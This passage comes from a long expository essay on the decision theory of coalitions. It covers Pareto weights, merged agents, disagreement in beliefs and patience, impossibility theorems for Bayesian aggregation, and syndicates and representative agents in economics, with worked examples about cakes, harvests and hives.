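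This also deals with Dai's case of two goals that cannot both succeed, in which one AI wants at least 60% of the accessible universe turned into paperclips and another wants at least 60% turned into staples. A merged agent with equal weights would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed. If the two AIs toss a coin before they build the new agent, each keeps a roughly even chance of having its goal pursued.

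The reply restores the equivalence only after the toss, when the coalition behaves like an ordinary maximiser towards anyone who deals with it. Before the toss, an outsider can still expose the difference. Suppose a baker who disapproves of gambling offers a cherry if Alice gets the cake without a draw. Bob will not agree to that, so the coalition turns down the cherry and tosses. No pair of weights would make a single agent do the same. The cherry makes it slightly more valuable to give Alice the cake, so the agent accepts the offer unless her weight is far enough below Bob's, in which case it gives Bob the cake outright. The offer has this effect because the coalition loses the cherry by holding the draw, whereas the argument for weighted sums assumed that members can draw lots without giving anything up.

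### When no coin is needed

Another commenter thought Ngo had not taken linear utility seriously enough. If Alice values cake in proportion to its amount, she will give up half a cake for certain in return for an even chance of slightly more than a whole one. Suppose each year's budget can buy either 12 cakes for Alice or 10 for Bob in half of the years, and either 10 for Alice or 12 for Bob in the rest. Splitting the budget evenly gives each of them an average of 5.5 cakes a year, while spending it all on whoever's cakes are cheaper that year gives each an average of 6.

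A composite with equal weights chooses the second policy without a tie or a coin flip, so this reply works from the day of signing. Chance events in the world can replace the coin. Harsanyi made a similar point against Diamond in 1975, when he asked why an official lottery should be fairer than "the great biological lottery produced by nature".

They do it only if they are reasonably even. If Alice were cheaper to supply in nine years out of ten, the same policy would leave Bob with an average of 1.2 cakes a year. He would probably hold out for a larger share. To give him one, the members would have to change the weights until some years were tied, then settle those years by a draw or a split. Ngo accepted the commenter's points but replied that the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less idealised.

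The commenter who proposed the single toss also expected most realistic graphs to be curved, because few agents value everything linearly. Suppose that a share x of the cake is worth √x to whoever eats it. With equal weights, the composite is highest when each gets half, which is worth about 0.71 to each, compared with 0.5 from a toss. If Alice's weight is twice Bob's, she gets four fifths. Maximizing an ordinary weighted sum requires sharing here, and the equivalence holds throughout.

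Curvature does not help with the kidney, because the kidney can't be divided and a member's expected utility rises linearly with the chance of getting it. Adding something divisible need not help either. In Epstein and Segal's example, the result in which both people expect 7 lies halfway along a flat stretch, even though the money could be divided in other ways.

### Writing fairness into the outcome

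A common defence of expected utility, which Bradley and Stefánsson associate with the philosopher John Broome, is that Diamond described the outcomes in too little detail. "Alice gets the kidney after a fair draw" is a different outcome from "Alice simply gets the kidney". If the first has utility 1.1 and the second 1, preferring the toss no longer breaks any axiom. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but note that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes and whether one can do so without contradiction.

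Whether the equivalence holds for a coalition depends largely on who cares about the draw. If Alice and Bob each care how others treat them, their own utility functions already include fairness. A weighted sum of those functions includes it too, so the equivalence holds before and after the toss.

If the two members care only about cake, a composite that valued fairness would have a goal that neither of them has. It would sometimes give up a crumb to have a coin decide who gets the cake, even when the weather would have given them the same chances without losing the crumb. Both members could then expect less cake, so the policy would not be Pareto-optimal. By Harsanyi's theorem, a group whose members care only about the cake can't want the coin for its own sake unless it gives up either the Pareto condition or expected utility. Garrabrant keeps the Pareto condition.

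Redescription can also make the claim empty. One reader suggested a utility function for Garrabrant's couple in which the value of Atlanta depends on whether the job offer came. That function fits their behavior, but so does one that assigns 1 to their actual policy and 0 to every other. The reader's function supports the description version of the claim but not the weighted-sum version, because nobody could derive it from Alice's and Bob's own utilities.

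Bradley and Stefánsson explore changing the assumptions about the individuals instead. A patient might value a 50% chance of a kidney at more than half the value of a kidney. If a kidney is worth 1 and the chance is worth 0.6, a coin toss gives the two patients a total of 1.2, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to either of them outright. They find that few theories of risk produce this result without special pleading, and that in the most successful one, people value chances as goods in themselves. On that view, a group can add up its members' interests and still prefer the coin toss, but the members no longer judge a lottery just by averaging the value of its prizes.

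### Composite agents as probability distributions

Ngo has since worked with two co-authors on a formal theory of composite agents. In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) represent an agent by a probability distribution over outcomes, which stands for both what the agent predicts and what it favours. Agent i's utility from outcome o is log Pᵢ(o), the logarithm of the probability it gives to o. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

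The members combine their probabilities by a *logarithmic pool*. The group's probability for an outcome is the product of the members' probabilities, each raised to the power of that member's weight, rescaled so that the total over all outcomes is 1. In effect, the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utilities, as Harsanyi would have it, but the group chooses outcomes at random, with better ones more likely, instead of maximising that function.

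A member benefits from joining if its expected utility is at least as high under the group's distribution P as under its own:

E_P[log Pᵢ] ≥ E_Pᵢ[log Pᵢ].

Suppose Alice and Bob could share a cake, Alice could get it all, or Bob could get it all. Alice gives these outcomes probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and Bob gives them 90%, 1% and 9%. With equal weights, the pool gives 93.75% to sharing and 3.125% to each of the others. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.358 to −0.318.

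Lee and colleagues prove that when there are at least three outcomes, some groups make every member strictly better off. With only two outcomes, they prove that two agents with different distributions can't both benefit. Suppose one agent gives outcome A a probability of 90% and the other gives it 60%. The first would gain only if the group gave A a probability above 90%, but the pooled probability always lies between the members' own. Even with three or more outcomes, some collections of agents are incompatible, meaning that no choice of positive weights makes them all better off.

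They also prove that unanimous benefit is impossible under a *linear pool*, which takes the weighted average of the members' probabilities. In the cake example, the pool gives 90% to sharing and 5% to each of the others, and each member's expected utility falls to −0.445. A linear pool is equivalent to picking one member at random and following its distribution, much like the contract under which a single coin toss decides which maximiser to build.

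This doesn't prove that such a toss is a bad bargain in the usual sense, since two patients can both prefer a toss for a kidney to a quarrel in which neither gets it. The patients compare the toss with a fallback they share, whereas Lee and colleagues compare the group with what each member's own distribution would bring about, and those distributions can't all prevail at once.

A member could also do better than their baseline, as measured by its own utility function. An ordinary expected utility maximiser with Alice's utilities would make sharing certain, which is worth log 0.9, or about −0.105. The pool benefits her because it moves part of the way towards certain sharing. In the two-outcome case, two ordinary maximisers who both favoured A would choose it, and neither would lose anything by joining the other.

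## Members with different beliefs or different patience

If Alice is confident that a coin will land heads and Bob is confident that it will land tails, they have a reason besides fairness to toss it for a cake, because each expects to win. Coalition members who disagree about facts can often all expect to gain from building such bets into their contract. A coalition that does so no longer acts like an agent with fixed Pareto weights.

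### A bet on the colour of a cake

In the original version of Critch and Russell's cake example, Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Neither cares about the colour. As before, each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0, and their robot looks at the cake before acting.

| Policy | Alice's expected utility, by her beliefs | Bob's expected utility, by his beliefs |
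|---|---|---|
| Always cut the cake in half | 20 | 20 |
| All to Alice if red, all to Bob if green | 0.9 × 30 = 27 | 0.9 × 30 = 27 |
| All to Bob if red, all to Alice if green | 0.1 × 30 = 3 | 0.1 × 30 = 3 |

Both prefer the second policy, which amounts to a bet on the colour. An onlooker who thought red and green equally likely would value that policy at only 15 for each of them and tell them to cut the cake.

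The merged agent that Dai proposed in 2008, with its averaged beliefs and utilities, would agree with the onlooker. With equal weights, it gives red a 50% probability and values a whole cake for either person at 15 and a halved cake at 20. The colour doesn't affect these values, so the agent always cuts the cake, and Alice and Bob each get 20 instead of the 27 they could have expected.

Unequal weights don't help. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, the agent gives her every cake and Bob gets nothing. At exactly two thirds or one third, a case Critch and Russell also check, the agent is indifferent between two options and could let the colour break the tie. When Alice's weight is one third, those options are cutting the cake and giving it all to Bob, so she never gets more than half and expects at most 20. Every agent with fixed weights therefore leaves at least one of them worse off than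 the bet does.

Members can bet on facts that don't otherwise affect their decisions, as when two people bet $100 on the year of Michael Jackson's birth. But their disagreement must be large enough for the stakes on offer. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, the bet would be worth 18 to each, so they would cut the cake instead. If they could divide the cake as finely as they liked, even this milder disagreement would lead to a bet. Suppose a share x is worth √x to whoever eats it. With equal starting weights, the best contract gives Alice 69% of a red cake and Bob 69% of a green one. Each then expects 0.721, compared with 0.707 from equal halves.

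### How the weights move

Critch and Russell proved a theorem that covers any number of steps. Suppose the coalition has taken actions a and made observations o. A Pareto-optimal policy next takes an action that maximises

wₐ Pₐ(o | a) Eₐ[Uₐ] + w_b P_b(o | a) E_b[U_b].

Here wₐ and w_b are the weights at signing. Pₐ(o | a) is the probability Alice's prior gave to these observations if the coalition took these actions. Eₐ[Uₐ] is the utility she now expects from the next action if the coalition follows the contract afterwards. Bob's terms are defined the same way. Apart from the complication about zero weights, a policy is Pareto-optimal if and only if, for some pair of starting weights, it obeys this rule after every history.

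The rule comes from the weighted sum of expected utilities that the members maximise when they sign. Alice's expected utility counts each possible history in proportion to how likely she thinks it is at signing, so a benefit to her adds more to the sum in a history she thinks likely than in one she thinks unlikely. If Alice and Bob share a prior, their probabilities for each history are equal and cancel out, which leaves the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

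In the cake example, suppose the weights start equal. If the cake is red, Alice's weight is multiplied by 0.9 and Bob's by 0.1, so she has 90% of the total weight. She gets the whole cake, since that requires only two thirds. The bet remains the best policy for any starting weight for Alice between 2/11 and 9/11.

In the field example, the weights can keep changing for years. Alice thinks each summer has a 60% chance of being wet. Suppose Bob puts it at 30%, the summers are independent, and neither ever changes their estimate. Every wet forecast then doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's, because 0.6/0.3 = 2. Every dry forecast multiplies Bob's weight relative to hers by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75. If they start out equal and six dry forecasts come in a row, Bob's weight is 28.7 times Alice's. A wet forecast the next year lowers the ratio to 14.4. After a wet forecast, the coalition should sow barley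 unless the ratio is more than nine, so the contract still prescribes sunflowers, whereas it would prescribe barley if the weights had stayed equal.

Alice's relative weight grows by about 21% a year in the long run if her 60% is right, and shrinks by about 17% a year if Bob's 30% is right. Both can happily sign the contract because each expects to end up with most of the influence.

These shifts resemble learning, but the coalition does not settle on one view of the weather. It judges what is good for Alice by her beliefs and what is good for Bob by his, however badly those beliefs have predicted the weather. A member who predicts badly loses influence over the choice of crop. Threats to leave can also shift the weights, but that is a separate effect that arises when enforcement is weak. Under a perfectly enforceable contract, Bob has to hand over a red cake even though he would now much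 rather cut it.

Critch and Russell were thinking of machines with several owners. If two states can't agree on what a shared AI system should do, they may race to build separate ones and spend less time on safety. Shared ownership is more attractive if each state expects 27 from it rather than 20. But the theorem doesn't determine the starting weights, and Critch notes that a machine can satisfy the theorem while ignoring one of its owners entirely. He also notes that owners may have reason to misreport their beliefs.

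### One agent that does not know whose world it is in

The coalition's policy is still the best policy for an unusual kind of single agent. Suppose someone tosses a coin before the contract takes effect. With probability wₐ it lands on Alice's side, and then the world works as Alice believes and the agent has her utility function. Otherwise the world works as Bob believes and the agent has his utility function. The agent knows this setup but never sees the coin. Critch and Russell's *mixture lemma* states that a policy is Pareto-optimal for Alice and Bob if and only if it is optimal for this agent for some wₐ.

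In the cake example with wₐ = ½, the agent starts out thinking that it is equally likely to be in either world. When it sees a red cake, it applies Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

The agent is now 90% sure that it is in Alice's world, where only Alice's cake counts. Giving her the whole cake is worth 0.9 × 30 = 27, cutting it is worth 20, and giving it all to Bob is worth 0.1 × 30 = 3, so the agent gives it to Alice, as the coalition does. The coalition's Pareto weights serve as the agent's probabilities, and the shift in weights is ordinary updating of those probabilities.

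This restores the description version of the claim. It also has more content than the construction that assigns utility 1 to whatever the coalition does, because anyone who knows the members' utilities, priors and starting weights can predict the policy. A coalition that gave Bob the red cakes and Alice the green ones would refute the lemma's description, because no starting weights fit that policy.

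The weighted-sum version no longer holds. The agent's utility depends on how the hidden coin landed as well as on who eats the cake, and no experiment could reveal the result, because no coin was tossed. Alice doesn't think there is a 50% chance that Bob's tastes are the correct ones. Critch calls the coin "a fiction" that ties together how the world works and what one ought to pursue, and acknowledges that people often consider linking the two a type error. He also suggests that it could explain why people commonly feel they are discovering the answer to a moral question. A person who acted roughly like such a mixture of outlooks would come to favour some values over others as evidence came in, and might experience that shift as a discovery.

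The same behaviour can be described without the coin. Suppose an agent thinks red is 50% likely and has the utility function 0.9Uₐ + 0.1U_b for red cakes and 0.1Uₐ + 0.9U_b for green ones. It also gives red cakes to Alice and green ones to Bob. But unlike Alice and Bob, this agent cares about the colour. Its utility function also depends on their beliefs, so it would have been different if Alice had been less sure of red.

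### Why beliefs and values do not combine separately

It would be tidier to combine the members' beliefs into one set of probabilities and their utilities into one utility function, then maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs*, asked for a procedure with four properties:

- The group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs.
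- The group's values depend only on the members' values.
- Where the members' beliefs are unanimous, the group adopts them.
- The group's decisions are always Pareto-optimal.

They proved that only a dictatorial procedure for combining beliefs has all four, meaning one that always adopts the beliefs of a particular member.

The cake shows where the clash comes from. Suppose the group thinks that the cake is red with probability q, and let A, H and B be the group's utilities for giving it to Alice, halving it and giving it to Bob. Alice and Bob both prefer their bet to halving the cake, and both prefer halving it to the reverse bet. A group that respects these preferences must satisfy

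qA + (1 − q)B > H > qB + (1 − q)A.

Subtracting the right-hand side from the left gives (2q − 1)(A − B) > 0, so the group either thinks red more likely and prefers Alice to have the cake, or thinks green more likely and prefers Bob to have it. It has to side with the same member on both questions. If it compromises on the probability by setting q to one half, the product is zero and the condition fails.

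The economist Philippe Mongin published a related theorem in 1995, and *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) explains it informally. The theorem assumes that the group respects unanimous preferences, and that the members and the group all satisfy the statistician Leonard Savage's axioms, which imply that each maximises expected utility under their own probabilities. If the members' beliefs and tastes are diverse enough, the group must then copy either one member's probabilities or one member's utility function. Under a stronger Pareto condition, which also covers cases where some members are indifferent, no group preferences are possible.

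Neither theorem applies to the agent in the mixture lemma, because the agent violates a premise of each. Its values depend on the members' beliefs, which Hylland and Zeckhauser rule out. Its utility also varies with the hidden coin, and Mongin excludes utilities that vary with the state of the world.

One might hope that the impossibility would disappear if the members were less dogmatic. Someone who considers several probabilities plausible may decline to rank two policies unless one is better under all of them. Danan and colleagues showed in 2016 that a group of this kind can respect unanimity and give every member positive weight only if all the members find at least one probability distribution plausible. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers members who find some distributions more plausible than others. Each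 has a function c(p), which is zero for the distributions that they find most plausible and larger for the rest. A member considers policy f at least as good as policy g if, for every distribution p,

expected utility of f under p + c(p) ≥ expected utility of g under p.

An implausible distribution thus has to favour g by a wide margin before it counts against f. Nakamura assumes that for each member there are two outcomes between which only that member has a preference. He proves that, at every p, the group's function must then be at least as large as each member's function multiplied by that member's weight. The group's function has to be zero at some distribution, so every member with a positive weight must find that distribution most plausible. If Alice finds a 60% chance of a wet summer most plausible and Bob finds 59% most plausible, the group has to ignore one of them, even if each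 finds the other's figure almost as plausible.

Nakamura cites an older finding about markets that matches this condition. When the total amount of goods is certain, traders with a similar kind of uncertainty can reach a Pareto-optimal allocation without betting if and only if they share a most plausible distribution. A coalition can avoid bets under the same condition that allows it to combine beliefs and values separately.

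Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, prove an impossibility result that holds even when the members consider exactly the same range of probabilities plausible. They require that if no member considers X at least as good as Y, the group doesn't either. In their example, a reform gives one politician 30 and the other −70 in one state of the world, and the reverse in a second state. The status quo gives both 0. Both politicians consider any probability from 20% to 80% plausible for the first state. At 80%, the reform is worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 70 = 10 to the first politician, and at 20% it is worth 10 to the second, so neither considers the status quo at least as good. But the average of their utilities under the reform is −20 in both states, so a group that maximised the average would prefer the status quo whatever the probabilities, which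 violates the requirement. In general, the requirement means that the group's tastes are determined by a single member, or by members who all hold the same single prior. This result threatens a coalition less than the other theorems do, because a contract can be Pareto-optimal without meeting the requirement.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Many writers respond to these theorems by giving up the Pareto principle. Mongin argued in 1997 that the principle is not compelling when people agree for opposite reasons, which he called *spurious unanimity*.

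Mongin's example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some of the poor country's citizens want the old way of life to end, and they think the bridge will end it by bringing in foreign goods and techniques. The rest want to keep the old way of life, and they think the bridge will add a little convenience without changing it, because their country is too small to interest foreign businesses. Both groups therefore favour the bridge. Mongin holds that an international organisation deciding whether to pay for it should give this agreement no weight, because the organisation needs reasons of its own and can take them only from the citizens' reasons, which conflict.

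The cake bet has the same structure. Alice and Bob both want the bet because each expects to eat the cake: Alice expects it to be red, and Bob expects it to be green. If they agreed on any probability for red, at least one of them would prefer to split the cake.

Mongin considered a narrower principle, under which a shared preference counts only if the members also agree on the rankings of probabilities and utilities behind it. This blocks the impossibility proof, which has to apply the Pareto principle to one genuine agreement and one spurious one. But he found that even agreement about probabilities can mislead. Suppose one ball in ten in an urn is white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in private and put it back. An observer asks each whether the number of white balls drawn is more likely to be odd or even. Both answer "odd". Only someone who had drawn a white ball would say so,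 since the other person's ball was probably black. The observer can therefore infer that both drew white balls and that the number is even. If the two hear each other's answers, they will work this out too and change their minds.

A disagreement that comes from private evidence may disappear once the members talk. If Bob is eager to bet on green because he has glimpsed the cake, his eagerness is evidence for Alice too. Critch and Russell assume that the members already know one another's priors and still don't want to revise their own. Critch calls this assumption unrealistic if Alice knows that Bob has seen things she hasn't, and suggests that she might give up some of her weight in return for his information.

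Mongin's argument about spurious unanimity does little to support the claim that a coalition behaves like a single agent when its members go on disagreeing. The argument concerns an observer who must justify deciding on behalf of others, but Alice and Bob decide for themselves. Each has a reason to sign the bet and doesn't need the other to share that reason. An adviser might persuade them that one of them must be badly wrong, but as long as each thinks the other is wrong, they will turn down a merged agent that always cuts the cake.

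### What averaging costs

A planner who disregards spurious unanimity can use a procedure much like Dai's. Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, shows that for groups of three or more, only one rule satisfies a set of six conditions. The rule averages the members' probabilities, rescales each member's utility function to run from 0 to 1, and adds the rescaled functions. The main condition counts a member's preference for a policy only when the disagreement about probabilities makes no difference to the policies being compared.

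Averaged probabilities have another defect. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates it with two gentlemen considering a duel. The first values winning at 1 and losing at −5, the second values winning at 1 and losing at 0, and both value not duelling at 0. Either the first man is stronger, the second is stronger, or the second has a better weapon. The first man gives these possibilities probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10%, and the second gives them 15%, 15% and 70%. Then both learn that the second man doesn't have a better weapon.

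| Whose expected utility from a duel | Before the news | After the news |
|---|---|---|
| First gentleman | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| Second gentleman | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Group that averages the members' current probabilities | −0.75 | −0.19 |
| Group that averages once, then updates by Bayes' rule | −0.75 | 0.08 |
| Group that uses geometric averages | −0.74 | 0.01 |

If a group takes an ordinary average of its members' probabilities, its decision after the news depends on whether it averages before or after the members update. A group that averages again after each update violates Bayes' rule and can't keep to its own plans. Dietrich proves that, under mild conditions and with at least three possible states, the only rules that avoid this add up the members' utilities and combine their probabilities by a weighted geometric average. Lee and colleagues use the same average, which is called the logarithmic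 pool.

A group that follows such a rule is a textbook rational agent, with beliefs separate from its values. But before the news, the group refuses to let the gentlemen fight, even though both want to. In the cake example, geometric averages with equal weights give the same 50% as ordinary averages, so the group cuts the cake. Members free to choose their contract would reject this agent too.

### Members with different patience

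Members who agree on every fact can still disagree about how much the future matters. A *discount factor* is the number by which someone multiplies utility that arrives a year later. Suppose Alice's is 0.9 and Bob's is 0.5. They own a hive, which they can open now for honey worth 10 to each, or in a year for honey worth 14 to each. If the coalition weights their utilities equally, opening it now scores 10 + 10 = 20 and waiting scores 14 × 0.9 + 14 × 0.5 = 19.6, so they open it now.

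The result changes when the same choice is a year away. Opening the hive after one year scores 10 × 0.9 + 10 × 0.5 = 14, and opening it after two scores 14 × 0.81 + 14 × 0.25 = 14.84, so the two members plan to wait the second year. But if they recalculate a year later with equal weights, opening at once scores 20 and waiting scores 19.6, so the group drops its plan and opens the hive, although neither member has changed their mind.

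In *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2011), Jackson and Yariv give an example of this kind and prove a general result about groups that consume something in common. If the members' discount factors differ, any collective utility function that respects unanimity and doesn't simply follow one member is time-inconsistent. Jackson and Yariv also asked people in a laboratory to choose for others with different discount factors. Three quarters of these planners were more impatient about immediate rewards than about later ones, and fewer than 2% were time-consistent.

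Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that the result depends on how consistency is defined. They distinguish three properties. Preferences are *time-consistent* if a plan that is best today is still best tomorrow. They are *time-invariant* if the ranking of future prospects doesn't depend on the date. They are *stationary* if, on any one date, delaying two options equally never changes which is better. Any two of these properties imply the third. Jackson and Yariv show that the group's preferences can't be stationary, but they assume time invariance. Without that assumption, the group can be time-consistent.

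The group then has to change its weights so that, after t years, each member's weight is proportional to their starting weight multiplied by their discount factor to the power t. Alice's weight relative to Bob's therefore grows by a factor of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 every year. One year after signing, opening the hive scores 1.8 × 10 + 10 = 28, while waiting scores 14 × (1.8 × 0.9 + 0.5) = 29.68, so the group waits, as it had planned. Alice's weight is about 19 times Bob's after five years and 357 times his after ten.

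Millner and Heal also prove that these moving weights are equivalent to fixed weights on each member's lifetime utility, counted from the starting date. On the day of signing, Alice already multiplies utility t years away by 0.9ᵗ and Bob multiplies it by 0.5ᵗ, so the contract only has to carry out the plan that was best on that day. The weighted-sum version of the claim therefore holds for members with different discount factors, but not for members with different priors. However, the composite has no single discount factor. If the members enjoy everything equally, as with the honey, it discounts the first year by a factor of 0.7, the second by about 0.76 and the third by about 0.81, and the factor approaches Alice's 0.9.

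A binding plan stops the members from resetting the weights. After a year, opening the hive is worth 10 to Bob and waiting is worth 7, so he would like to start again with equal weights. Waiting is worth 12.6 to Alice, so she won't release him from the plan. Jackson and Yariv similarly write that groups which don't follow a dictator need commitment devices or will reverse their decisions.

The signing date matters to anyone who deals with the coalition. A person with a constant discount factor treats the same offer the same way in any year. But two coalitions with identical members and contracts may treat it differently if one signed ten years earlier, because the patient member has gained much more weight in the older coalition.

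A separate question is whether it is fair to hold people to the weights set on the first day. Millner and Heal imagine twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ten years later, Ada has spent most of hers and Bertha has saved. A planner with time-invariant preferences would give Ada some of Bertha's savings, so that they again had equal shares of what is left. Millner and Heal expect most people to find this unfair. They think time invariance describes successive generations better, because people who inherit a nation's oil, and who never signed the original plan, will decide afresh how fast to extract it.

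There is some evidence that real groups keep to such plans. In a 2014 study of household consumption cited by Millner and Heal, Adams and colleagues strongly rejected a model in which the household has one discount factor and fixed weights, but found considerable support for one in which the weights shift in line with each person's patience. The laboratory results are less informative on this point because the planners made one-off choices and never had to decide whether to stick to an earlier one. Their choices are evidence against stationarity but can't establish time inconsistency.

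If members differ in both beliefs and patience, the two effects multiply. On the field, a wet forecast doubles Alice's weight relative to Bob's, and their discount factors multiply it by 1.8 each year, so a wet year raises it 3.6-fold. A dry year supports Bob's view of the weather but still raises her relative weight by about 3%.

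## Observing only the group's totals: markets and households

A grocer who supplies Alice and Bob sees what they buy together but not who eats it, and a bank sees which risks they take but not how they split the profits. Much of the data on real groups covers only such totals, so it matters whether totals alone can show that a group is not a single agent.

Suppose Alice and Bob have a contract with fixed Pareto weights wₐ and w_b. For any basket of goods X, let

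U(X) = the highest value of wₐUₐ + w_bU_b over all ways of dividing X between them.

Their contract divides every basket in the best way, so they buy the affordable basket with the highest U(X). The grocer is therefore still dealing with one agent, whose utility function depends only on the group's totals. Chiappori and Ekeland (2011) call this construction Samuelson's index, after the economist Paul Samuelson, in their review *New Developments in Aggregation Economics*. But U(X) generally depends on the weights, and in many groups nobody has fixed them.

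### When it doesn't matter who has the money

A group's purchases depend on who holds the wealth, as the trades on offer did in Soares's market. With the same utility functions as before, Alice spends two thirds of her money on peppers and Bob spends one third of his. Suppose peppers and mushrooms cost 1 each, and Alice and Bob have 200 between them. They buy about 117 peppers if Alice owns 150 of it and about 83 if Bob does.

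Now suppose they sign a contract to pool their money and split it equally. They then buy 100 peppers and 100 mushrooms, no matter who earned the money. An agent that maximised the sum of their utilities would buy the same basket.

Even without a contract, the totals can look like one agent's choices if people's tastes are similar enough. Suppose Alice spends £20 plus 30% of her income on food, and Bob spends £50 plus 30% of his. Together they spend £70 plus 30% of their joint income, so moving £10 from one to the other doesn't change the total. If Bob instead spent 50% of each extra pound on food, moving £10 from Alice to him would raise the total by £2.

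The economist Giovanni Antonelli found the general condition in 1886, and W. M. Gorman developed it in the 1950s. For each good, a graph of each person's spending against income must be a straight line, and everyone's lines must be parallel. Combined demand then depends only on prices and total income, and it matches what a single agent maximizing some utility function would choose.

Chiappori and Ekeland report strong evidence from spending surveys against both requirements. Economists have relaxed the first by replacing total income with a statistic that also reflects how unequally people share it. The lines can then curve, but members still need nearly identical preferences. Even where a representative agent exists, its utility can be a poor guide to welfare. Chiappori and Ekeland cite examples in which a reform raises the representative agent's utility but makes every real person worse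 off.

A large market's total purchases may reflect almost none of its members' rationality. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed in the 1970s that, with at least as many traders as goods, the market's net purchases can respond to prices in practically any way that satisfies a few bookkeeping rules. This supports Wentworth's view that a market need not have a utility function of its own.

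### Sharing a gamble

In 1968, Robert Wilson asked the corresponding question about risk: when does a group that makes a risky decision together and shares the proceeds act like one person? He called such a group a *syndicate*.

The answer depends on the members' *risk tolerance*, defined as

t(x) = −u′(x)/u″(x),

where u′ is the slope of the utility function at wealth x and u″ is the rate at which that slope changes. To avoid a small fair gamble with variance v, a person with tolerance t would pay about v/(2t). With an exponential utility function, −e^(−x/t), the tolerance is t at every level of wealth.

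Suppose Alice's tolerance is 10 and Bob's is 30, and they agree on all probabilities. If a venture brings in a total of z, their contract gives Alice x and Bob z − x so as to maximise

−wₐe^(−x/10) − w_be^(−(z − x)/30).

At the best division, moving a penny from one to the other leaves the sum unchanged. Solving that condition gives

Alice's share: z/4 + k

Bob's share: 3z/4 − k, where k = 7.5 × ln(3wₐ/w_b).

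The weights affect only k, a fixed payment from one member to the other. Alice always takes a quarter of the risk and Bob three quarters. With this split, the weighted sum equals a negative constant times e^(−z/40), which is the utility function of one agent with tolerance 40.

Suppose someone offers Alice and Bob a coin toss that pays 50 on heads and costs 20 on tails. Neither would take it alone: Bob would pay about 2 to avoid it, and Alice about 13. If they share the gains and losses in the ratio 1:3, the toss is worth 0.33 to Alice and 0.99 to Bob, so they accept. An agent with tolerance 40 values the whole toss at 1.32, the sum of those two amounts. An outsider could offer the pair any number of gambles without learning anything about their weights.

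*Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules* (Hara and Kuzmics, 2004) restates Wilson's general result that a group's risk tolerance is the sum of its members' risk tolerances, each measured at that member's share of the total. When the total changes slightly, each member's part of the change is proportional to their risk tolerance.

The weights drop out of this sum only in special cases, such as when risk tolerance changes linearly with wealth, at the same rate for every member. Moving a pound from Alice to Bob then lowers her tolerance by as much as it raises his. This is Gorman's condition again, with risk tolerance in place of spending. Exponential utility functions satisfy it because their risk tolerance doesn't change with wealth, so the rate is zero for every member.

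A logarithmic and a square-root utility function do not. If Alice's utility is ln x, her tolerance is x. If Bob's is √y, his tolerance is 2y. Suppose they have 100 in total:

| Alice's weight relative to Bob's | Alice's share | Bob's share | Group's risk tolerance | Coin toss: win 10.8 or lose 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.9 | 80 | 20 | 120 | Refuse |
| 1.1 | 20 | 80 | 180 | Accept |

Each row still describes one agent as long as the weights stay fixed, but predicting that agent's choices requires knowing the weights as well as the utility functions.

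The composite can also differ from both members. With the weights in the second row, Alice gets 85% of a total of 1 but only 2% of a total of 10,000. The group's attitude to risk is therefore close to hers when the group is poor and close to Bob's when it is rich. Hara and Kuzmics prove more generally that, as the total grows, the members whose risk tolerance rises fastest with wealth end up with nearly all of the total.

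In all these examples, each member's share depends only on the total, not on whose venture failed. Aase (2022), in *Optimal Risk Sharing in Society*, calls this the mutuality principle and relates it to pandemics. Sharing protects Alice from a loss that only she suffers, but it cannot protect everyone from a fall in the total.

The group behaves like a single agent only because the contract picks the best division of each total. In *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, Jackson and Yariv (2020) use a stricter definition, under which the agent's preferences over totals must match a weighted average of the members' utilities from what each receives. They show that this requires utility to be linear in the amount received. Alice and Bob's exponential utilities fail this test because the weighted average for a given total depends on how they split it.

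### Bets that cancel out

Members with different beliefs bet against each other, and those bets show up in who gets what. They may leave no trace in the totals. Suppose Alice thinks a wet summer 60% likely and Bob thinks it 30% likely, and both now have logarithmic utility functions and equal weights. The best contract gives Alice 0.6/(0.6 + 0.3), or two thirds, of whatever they earn in a wet year, and 0.4/(0.4 + 0.7), or 36%, in a dry one. For a total of z, the weighted sum is, apart from a constant,

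0.9 × ln z in a wet year and 1.1 × ln z in a dry one.

The pair therefore chooses joint investments as a single agent would if it had a logarithmic utility function and thought a wet summer 45% likely. Dai's merged agent would also assign a wet summer a 45% probability. Unlike the pair, it would split every total equally, but a bank that saw only the investments could not tell the two apart.

In *Wilson's Theory of Syndicates Revisited*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1981) work through an example of this kind, then one in which the second member has a square-root utility function. In the second example, no single utility function and set of probabilities fits the group, even if an observer sees only totals.

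Wilson concluded that a group whose members hold different beliefs acts like one person if and only if, in each state of the world, every member's share is a straight-line function of the total. In *The Theory of Syndicates and Linear Sharing Rules*, Amershi and Stoeckenius (1983) showed that this condition is sufficient but not necessary.

Their counterexample has three members, and we can illustrate it with the wet-summer numbers. Suppose Carol joins Alice and Bob with a square-root utility function and a belief of exactly 45%. Alice and Bob already act like one agent that believes 45%. Because Carol shares that belief, the three together act like one agent too. But their shares are curved, because a logarithmic and a square-root utility function don't produce straight-line sharing. Bob and Carol alone would not act like one agent, and neither would the trio if Carol's belief moved to 50%.

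### One utility function or an efficient agreement

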